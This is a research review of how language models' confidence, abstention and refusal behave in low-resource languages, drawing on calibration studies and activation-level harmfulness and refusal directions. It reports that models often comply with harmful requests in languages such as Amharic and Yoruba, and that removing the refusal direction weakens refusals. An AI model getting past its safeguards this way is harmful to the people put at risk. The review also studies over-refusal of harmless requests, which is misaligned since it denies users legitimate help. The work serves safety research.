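*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* reports that accuracy on knowledge questions fell by 6.5 points, while confidence fell by only 3.3. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. The paper does not explain this difference.

One possible reason is that a reasoning question usually contains the information needed to answer it. A model that can't follow the question has little basis for preferring any option, so its confidence drops. A knowledge question depends on memory, and a model can recall a wrong fact as readily as a right one. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

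The reasoning questions may also have been too easy to reveal the problem. In two of the five reasoning datasets, the models got at least 99.9% of the English questions right and lost no more than 2.7 points in other languages. In another, language models had translated nearly all the questions, and accuracy didn't fall. In the only reasoning dataset translated entirely by people, confidence fell less than accuracy, as usual (1.4 points compared with 2.7), but that dataset covers just five languages. Mathematics is the best counterexample, because people translated 70% of those questions and confidence still kept pace with accuracy.

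The researchers also gave the models human and language-model translations of the same questions, and accuracy was higher on the language-model translations in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 92.6% on the language-model translation and 83.5% on the human one, and the models were more over-confident on the human one. Language-model translations are probably easier because they stay closer to the English wording. Real users write their own sentences, so the table may well understate the gaps.

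### Smaller models in more languages

Decision models are specially trained to report probabilities, and only one of these 14 languages, Swahili, is in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource group. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in over 100 languages. The table below shows some of the results on a multiple-choice exam. Each cell gives accuracy, calibration error and AUROC, in per cent.

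| Language | Llama 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2 / 4.6 / 80.4 | 57.4 / 20.7 / 74.7 |
| Spanish | 52.0 / 18.2 / 71.7 | 51.1 / 28.2 / 71.1 |
| Hindi | 39.9 / 28.3 / 62.1 | 42.3 / 30.2 / 70.1 |
| Swahili | 32.2 / 23.8 / 61.1 | 31.3 / 32.0 / 58.2 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 / 8.2 / 58.0 | 26.4 / 30.1 / 60.7 |

Llama 3 has a low calibration error in Yoruba, but its probabilities are of very little use for identifying which answers are wrong. The exam has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The model scores close to that, and its calibration error is low because its probabilities are about as low as its accuracy.

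Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if Llama 3 declined half of its wrong answers in each language, it would also decline 11% of its right answers in English and 39% in Yoruba.

AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English in all eight model families. On a reading test in 122 languages, Llama 3's AUROC also tended to be lower in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (correlation 0.66). The signal therefore tends to be weakest in low-resource languages, where a cautious model would rely on it most.

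The direction of the calibration errors depends on the model. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English but under-confident in other languages, while Aya was over-confident in every language. If both used a single confidence threshold, Llama 3 would abstain too often outside English and Aya too rarely. Llama 3's excess abstentions would then result from poor calibration rather than sound caution.

Llama 3's calibration errors may be overstated. Across the exam, its average confidence was only 7 points below its accuracy, but the reported calibration error is 22 points. The reported Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) also looks too low for an error of that size. AUROC is the safer comparison because it doesn't depend on how researchers group the answers.

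### Better signals inside the model

Some of the missing signal seems to be present inside the model but absent from its output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also applied the final output step to earlier layers and checked how much probability each layer gave to the answer the model eventually chose. Calibration was best at the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best earlier, typically after layer 24 of 32. They suggest that training centred on English has shaped the last layer at the expense of other languages.

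A method called LACE averages the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in a given language. On the exam, it raised average AUROC from 64.1% to 72.9% for Llama 3 and from 65.2% to 79.4% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. It barely changed Aya's AUROC on the exam and lowered it from 72.9% to 69.8% on the reading test. The benefit is smaller outside multiple-choice tests. On open-ended trivia questions, Llama 3's calibration error fell from 25.7% to 21.1% outside English but rose in English.

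LACE needs labelled questions in each language, and these are scarce in low-resource languages. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tried to avoid needing them in every language. They trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They trained it only on French questions, then used it unchanged in five other languages.

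With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 82% in French, 82% in Spanish, 73% in Polish and 70% in English. A probe trained on Polish or English did 8 or 9 points better. Internal signs of error therefore seem to be partly shared between languages and to transfer best between related ones. English had the lowest score even though it has more training text than any other language, so the amount of text evidently didn't make up for English being less similar to French.

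Kyriakou and colleagues tested only well-resourced languages, so we don't know how well a probe would transfer to Kannada or Yoruba. Probes and LACE also show only what an outside observer can extract from the activations, and that information may not affect whether the model answers or refuses.

### Asking models to abstain

A more direct test is whether models decline the questions they would get wrong. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested existing abstention methods in high-resource languages and in seven low-resource ones, including Kannada, Telugu and Tamil. They counted a decision as correct if the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The multilingual model Aya-13B scored 8.4% lower on average in the low-resource languages.

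One method was to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Aya's score on exam questions fell from 61.3% in high-resource languages to 48.6% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, it gave nearly every question the same confidence, such as 0.8, so the number gave almost no indication of which answers were likely to be wrong.

Feng and colleagues got better results by having the model review its own answer in related languages. The model first answers the question, then writes three short reviews, each in a language close to the question's in features such as grammar, ancestry or geography. It then uses the reviews to decide whether the answer is right. For GPT-4 on exam questions, this raised the average score in the low-resource languages to 67.8%, compared with 62.1% for the best existing method. The score in high-resource languages was 78.5%, so the reviews closed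 only part of the gap.

A weak model can score well on these tests by never answering. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, another Aya model got 31.3% of Bengali exam questions right, so it would have scored about 69% by declining them all. That is higher than the 62.1% that Aya-13B reached in Bengali with reviews in related languages. The two tests aren't identical, but a score in the sixties doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at detecting its own errors.

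The reviews can also be wrong, so *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule for when to ignore them. The model judges its answer several times without reviews and several times with them. If its judgements without reviews are firm and the reviews change them relatively little, it keeps the original judgement. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote over the judgements made with reviews in all the languages.

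For GPT-4o, the rule raised the average score across eight languages from 72.5% to 73.8% on exam questions and from 73.0% to 75.4% on commonsense questions. In Kannada, the exam score rose from 63.9% to 67.1%. For ChatGPT, an older, simpler method did slightly better on the commonsense questions than either kind of review. Models can evidently improve their self-assessment in low-resource languages by checking their work, but the gains are modest and each question takes many extra steps.

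### Hedging in words

Users usually see a model's confidence expressed in phrases such as "I think" or "it is definitely" rather than as a probability. These phrases would be useful if models hedged more when they were more likely to be wrong.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models nearly 7,500 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Example answers showed the models how to include phrases expressing how certain they were. People then labelled GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong expressions of certainty.

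GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese (77.1%) and Mandarin (75.8%), but 59% of its phrases in Japanese were weak, while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong. A difference in accuracy of less than two points can't account for the difference in hedging. Linguists have found the same contrast between human speakers of the two languages, so GPT-4o seems to have learned how people usually talk in each.

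Within a language, GPT-4o's wording was some guide to whether its answer was correct. In English it got about 19% of all questions wrong, but only 11% of those it answered with strong certainty. In Mandarin the figures were about 24% and 18%. The Llama models were no more accurate when they sounded certain than when they hedged.

Readers also adjust to the hedging habits of each language. When bilingual speakers chose whether to rely on an answer or look it up, they were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A model that follows a language's hedging habits may therefore give users little warning that its answer could be wrong.

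None of the five languages is low-resource, and the models hedged because the prompts told them to. Anthropic looked at unprompted behaviour in a July 2026 study of the values Claude expresses in real conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the study covered 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages people use most with Claude. Anthropic analysed only conversations that involved trade-offs or subjective judgements, and controlled for task and topic.

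*One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) places replies on four scales, including one from deference to caution and another from candour to execution. It defines caution as guarding against risk and harm, and candour as making uncertainty prominent.

Claude showed the most caution in English, where it also leaned towards candour. In Arabic it leaned away from both. Models are usually more accurate in English, so if Claude's expressed doubt matched its chance of error, it should be more cautious in Arabic than in English. The study also gives no sign that Claude is generally more cautious in languages other than English.

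The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after those controls. A Claude model also assigned the labels, although Anthropic checked some by hand and tested for language bias with translated conversations. More importantly, the study didn't record whether Claude's answers were right. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lists uneven training data and local conversational norms among the possible causes. In well-resourced languages, hedging seems to depend more on style than on whether the answer is wrong. This hasn't been tested in Yoruba or Kannada.

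### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the request

All this concerns a model's confidence that its answer is correct. When a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the relevant confidence is in whether the request is harmless.

The closest measurements come from tests in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, where models labelled requests as harmful or harmless. On the largest test, PolyGuardPrompts, accuracy fell from 90.8% in English by an average of 4.7 points in the other languages, but confidence fell by only 1.5 points. Confidence also fell less than accuracy in a second test, while in a third they fell about equally. Models can therefore get worse at recognising harm without becoming correspondingly less confident. This is evidence against the idea that growing doubt causes the extra refusals, but it is indirect because the models were labelling requests, not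 deciding whether to help.

None of the studies of refusal links a model's refusal of a harmless request to a measure of its uncertainty about that request. Studies by Garg and colleagues and by Dahir, along with *TukaBench*, recorded whether models refused harmless requests, but not how certain the models were that those requests were harmful. Nawal and colleagues checked whether models understood each request, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much replies varied between attempts, but both did so only for harmful requests.

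To test whether uncertainty explains why a model refuses more harmless requests in Kannada than in English, a researcher would need to read the model's internal estimate of harm for each request in both languages and compare it with the reply. If the model is being cautious, the extra Kannada refusals should fall mostly on requests it rates as neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. If it rates those requests as clearly harmful, it has made a confident mistake. If it rates them as clearly harmless and refuses anyway, the fault lies somewhere between recognising harm and acting on it.

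## Whether models recognise harm in low-resource languages and fail to act on it

A model that answers a dangerous request in Swahili may have failed to detect the danger, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can investigate this by recording an open model's activations as it reads a request and checking whether they encode an estimate of the request's harmfulness.

### How a harmfulness score works

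The harmfulness score measures how far a request lies along the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Researchers usually record a layer's activations, a list of several thousand numbers, at the end of the request, when the model has read all of it. If μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the two averages, the direction, scaled to a length of 1, is

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

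A new request with activations h then has the score

s = h · v

Suppose a model had only two activations per request, averaging (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Along v, the average harmful request scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2. A new request with activations (3, 2) scores 3.4, which is closer to the harmful average.

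Here, AUROC is the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one. AUROC would stay the same if all the scores dropped by 2 in another language.

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps inside models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, presented in 2025, reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model represent harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing whether the model represents the instruction as harmful. The researchers' online summary adds that a model may refuse an instruction it internally represents as harmless.

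### Scores that shift downwards but stay separable

The largest test of these scores across languages uses the PolyRefuse dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created it in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by machine-translating English requests into 13 languages. Aziz and colleagues extended it to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each. The harmless requests are everyday instructions. Aziz and colleagues gave the requests to three models and had GPT-4o-mini label the replies.

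This table shows the average for ten high-resource languages before each arrow and for six low-resource languages after it. The separation d′ and threshold c are calculated from the published refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% → 28.8% | 0.9% → 13.5% | 3.4 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% → 70.3% | 1.7% → 10.1% | 3.7 → 1.8 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
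| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% → 32.5% | 0.6% → 5.9% | 3.5 → 1.1 | 0.8 → 1.0 |

Averaged over the models, refusal of harmful requests falls from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Refusal of harmless requests rises from about 1% to 9.8%. Aziz and colleagues describe this as remaining low, which is fair in absolute terms. Judged by behaviour alone, the models have lost most of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

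Harmful and harmless requests produce distinguishable activations even in some languages where models rarely refuse the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction in the activations from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other 13. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests was above 85% in most languages and well above chance in all of them. However, harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse more harmful requests in those languages, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

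Aziz et al. and Wang et al. also found that removing such a direction makes models refuse much less often, which is evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often register harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. This is reasonable, but an AUROC of 85% is far from perfect, and the signal can be weaker as well as shifted. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and even the best balanced threshold would misclassify 23% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones.

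### A repair with 64 examples per language

If the information is present but the threshold is wrong, a small correction should help. Aziz and colleagues built one in three steps:

1. They gave each request ten scores, based on directions from the ten high-resource languages.
2. They trained a simple classifier to label requests as harmful or harmless from those scores. One version used only high-resource examples, and another added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
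3. While the model wrote its reply, they pushed its activations towards refusal if the classifier had labelled the request harmful, and away from refusal otherwise.

These are the average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages, in per cent, with harmful requests before the slash and harmless ones after it:

| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
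|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 / 13.5 | 55.1 / 16.4 | 62.7 / 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 8.7 | 90.8 / 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 / 5.9 | 24.3 / 5.2 | 48.0 / 6.5 |

With the target-language examples, average selectivity reached 54.5 points, compared with 34 for the unrepaired models. Two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST therefore did not improve selectivity, and AdaSteer reduced it sharply, causing models to refuse over half of the harmless requests.

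The repair's success is evidence about the cause because a threshold can only sort requests by information already in the scores. If harmful and harmless Khmer requests had the same range of scores, moving the threshold would raise or lower both refusal rates together. The purest test changed only the threshold on a single high-resource direction, and one or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve classification. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked less well. A random direction, calibrated on the same examples, did worse than the ten-score classifier in all three models. The full repair does slightly more than recalibrate, because it also adds the 64 examples to the about 4,000 high-resource ones used to train the classifier.

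Llama is the exception, because the repair lowered its selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 points without target-language examples. With them, selectivity rose to 41.5. Examples also helped less when they came from a different low-resource language than the one being tested. The classifier's average F1 score for Llama was then 0.63, compared with 0.80 when the languages matched. For Gemma, both scores were about 0.91. Llama's activations evidently contain usable information about harm, but the position of that information varies more from language to language.

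Even after the repair, the models failed to refuse many harmful requests, and the main reason differed between them. In Gemma, 94% of these failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model still didn't refuse after the push. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful requests and the model failed to refuse most of those.

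Qwen's apparent failures to act on harm it recognises in Amharic may come from difficulty writing the language. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and small models often deflect in Amharic. A model that recognises harm and then produces nonsense would therefore be counted as failing to act on it.

The last number in each cell of the table is the most relevant to extra refusals. The repair raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.8% to 12.7% on average, so nearly all of its benefit came from refusing more harmful requests. The version without target-language examples slightly lowered refusals of harmless requests for Gemma, mainly because they fell from 30.4% to 19.6% in Yoruba. In those cases, Gemma's activations seem to have contained enough information to identify the requests as harmless, but the model had refused them anyway.

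### How large the rise in harmless refusals is

Yoruba accounts for a large part of the rise. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished them. Without Yoruba, the average refusal rate for harmless requests drops from 9.8% to 6.5%. In Swahili, Gemma and Llama refused only about 1% of harmless requests, no more than in high-resource languages.

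Labelling errors may explain much of the rest. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 labels in the low-resource languages by hand, using English translations. GPT-4o-mini had mislabelled 32 of the 473 non-refusals as refusals, an error rate of 6.8%. If such errors were equally common for harmful and harmless requests, the true refusal rate for harmless requests would be nearer 4% than 9.8%, which is still higher than the 1% in high-resource languages. Qwen3Guard, another automatic judge, labelled even more responses to harmless requests as refusals than GPT-4o-mini did in the four low-resource languages where they were compared, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

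### Poor separation outside English

Wang and colleagues had interpreted the original PolyRefuse differently. They found that the directions for 14 languages were roughly parallel, so the step from harmless to harmful points roughly the same way in, say, German and Thai. But harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, and Wang and colleagues concluded that this leaves models open to harmful requests in other languages.

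They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, this compares the average distance to requests of the same kind, a, with the average distance to requests of the other kind, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Yoruba's score of 0.32 was oddly high, given that Llama complied with 83% of the harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests formed a compact cluster that was still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

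Ivanova tested languages with even less text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, she added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and ran Qwen2.5-14B on them:

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 75% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 39% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 8% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 0.046 |

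The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed substantially. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English direction. It matched better at later layers (about 35 to 40, compared with layer 30 for English), and the Tajik direction matched better at earlier ones (20 to 25). Bashkir and Tajik therefore both have a signal, but in a different part of the network from English. Whether this counts as a failure to recognise harm depends partly on the definition, since a later step that uses layer 30 would miss a signal that only appears at layer 35.

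A model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when its silhouette score is low, because the silhouette score counts distance in every dimension, while a harmfulness score uses only one. Suppose a model represents each request as 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful and harmless requests differ by an average of 4 in just one of those numbers. The average distance is about 14.1 between two requests of the same kind and 14.7 between two of different kinds, so the silhouette score is only 0.04, slightly below Bashkir's. A score based on the one number that differs would still have an AUROC of 99.8%.

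The silhouette score also varies a lot between similar models. For Yoruba, it was 0.29 in Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.085 in Ivanova's test of Qwen2.5-14B. Ivanova's results are better evidence that directions diverge in very low-resource languages than that harm is undetectable there. She also relied on machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so some of the Bashkir results may be due to poor translation.

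### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

A more serious conflict comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote versions adapted to local culture.

Their main measure is how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests survives in the other language:

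retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Here r is the harmful average minus the harmless average, without scaling. If r_English is (3, 4) and r_other is (1, 0.5), the retained share is (3 + 2) / 25, or 20%.

The retained share was below 10% in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. In several combinations it was negative, meaning harmful requests scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction.

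Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode the concepts but don't route them to refusal. As evidence that the concepts are encoded, they report that the direction for literal translations was almost the same as the direction for localised versions, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical directions). This compares two versions in the same language, so it doesn't show that the model links either to the English concept. The similarity is also partly due to the method, because each direction is calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless requests. Any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless sets would therefore appear in both directions.

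The evidence that little of the English signal survives is stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with the findings of Aziz and colleagues. If English harmful and harmless requests differ by four times their spread, and only 10% of that difference survives while the spread stays the same, AUROC would be only 61%. Both studies included Amharic and Swahili and tested Qwen2.5 models at nearly the same layer, so they can't both be right about the same requests.

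The requests differed, however. PolyRefuse consists of machine translations, which may keep enough English wording to make English directions work better, while Oppong and colleagues used translations that native speakers had corrected. Their study is also correlational, and they warn that splitting words into many tokens may distort the results, especially in Amharic.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

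The choice of harmless requests matters most. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on a model's English activations and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. They did this first with everyday instructions as the harmless requests, as in PolyRefuse, and then with XSTest, an English test whose harmless requests sound dangerous, like the question about killing a Python process.

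This table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the share of harmless lookalikes that the best balanced threshold would misclassify as harmful, calculated from AUROC by assuming that the scores of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes are each normally distributed with equal variance.

| Language | AUROC, everyday requests | AUROC, lookalikes | Lookalikes misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
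| English | 100% | 99.7% | 3% |
| French | 100% | 99.3% | 4% |
| Hindi | 100% | 93.1% | 15% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% | 28% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% | 29% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% | 46% |

Harm seems almost perfectly detectable even in Amharic with everyday requests, but the Amharic result is close to guessing with lookalikes. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave very similar results in the low-resource languages but did better in Hindi (98.0%).

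Models can probably make the easy comparison by topic alone. A request about weapons differs from one about recipes in almost every content word, so a model could separate them after recognising a few Amharic words. The models' weak general ability in these languages makes this more likely. Aziz and colleagues gave their three models an exam in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, and scores ranged from 23% to 35%, where guessing would get about 25%.

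Balani and Panda argue that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their test shows only that a boundary learned from English lookalikes fails in Amharic. Amharic might have a usable boundary of its own, but they didn't train a classifier on Amharic examples to find out. The English boundary was also learned from only 450 requests, each described by 3,584 numbers, so it could easily include details specific to English.

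Translation errors are another possible cause. A small error rarely makes a request for a recipe sound criminal, but it can turn a request about stopping a program into one about killing a person, and then the label "harmless" is wrong. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the requests back into English and comparing the wording. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same quality score, yet AUROC fell by 21 points in Telugu, 4 in Arabic and 2 in Vietnamese. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the same small system translated in both directions, so the check could have missed errors that were reversed on the way back.

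The number of tokens per word may also matter. It accounts for roughly half of the link between a language's resources and the drop in AUROC, but with nine languages, the effects of token count and resources are hard to separate. Hindi needs about as many tokens per word as Amharic in Qwen, but its AUROC drops far less.

### Different languages, models or requests

Differences between languages explain some of the disagreement. Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1 of the Joshi scheme, one class below Swahili and Amharic, so models may well lack a signal in Bashkir and Tajik that they have in the other two.

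In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied five Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for them. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, which makes the comparison harder than in PolyRefuse. Even so, the harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the middle of the network. The difference vectors between harmful and harmless requests were 33% to 41% shorter in the Indian languages, so by Oppong and colleagues' measure these languages retained roughly 53% to 60% of the English signal. They also found that the harmfulness direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in English and all five Indian languages, so the separation between recognising harm and refusing isn't peculiar to English.

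Models also differ. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) analysed the same three models as Aziz and colleagues in eight high- and medium-resource languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler directions, to find those that predict harmful replies and those that identify the language. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the two kinds of direction overlapped considerably, with average cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma, the similarities were mostly around 0.1.

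If harm and language share directions, switching to Hindi could by itself change a model's harmfulness score. Differences in this overlap may explain why Gemma kept the best separation in low-resource languages. With only three models, the pattern could also be a coincidence. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also trained the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen themselves but used a public set for Gemma, which may explain part of the difference.

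Balani and Panda disagree with Aziz and colleagues, but both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic, so the choice of language or model can't explain the disagreement. When Balani and Panda used everyday requests, they got the same result as Aziz and colleagues. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harmless requests a model should be able to recognise. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters can detect blatant harm in many low-resource languages but often fail to refuse it. They are much worse at distinguishing a dangerous request from an innocent one that sounds like it.

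### What this implies for benign refusals

The downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found would by itself make models refuse fewer benign requests, as in the earlier score-and-threshold example, so something else must be increasing these refusals.

Poor separation between harmful and harmless requests could explain why models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) finds that the harmless requests models wrongly refuse overlap with harmful ones in the models' activations. If this overlap grows in low-resource languages, as Balani and Panda's results suggest, a model with an unchanged refusal threshold would refuse more of these requests. It would be mistaking them for harmful ones, possibly with high confidence.

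Garg and colleagues found extra refusals of everyday instructions in Indian languages. Qwen2.5-7B's activations separate these instructions from harmful requests almost perfectly in Telugu, yet the larger Qwen2.5-72B refused 15% of them in that language. Some of those responses were probably mislabelled as refusals, and the two models may differ, but poor recognition of harm is unlikely to explain the rest. When d′ calculated from a model's behaviour drops, the model may therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally but fail to use that information.

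A model could also refuse a request that its activations mark as harmless, which would be the reverse of the failure that Aziz and colleagues describe. Gemma's Yoruba refusals fit this pattern. The trigger could be the language itself, a habit of opening replies in that language with an apology, or an inability to do the task, which the model expresses in the same words as a safety refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports partial support for the idea that no single direction captures over-refusal across tasks, so several of these causes may operate at once.

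In none of these cases does the model refuse because it is unsure whether the request is harmful, except perhaps for lookalikes near the threshold. Aziz and colleagues' repair made models refuse some harmless requests they had previously answered, and these were closer to the classifier's boundary than the ones the models still answered. But this finding may not apply to refusals that models produce without the repair. Checking that would require only a harmfulness score and a reply for each harmless request, which Aziz and colleagues' experiments already provide.
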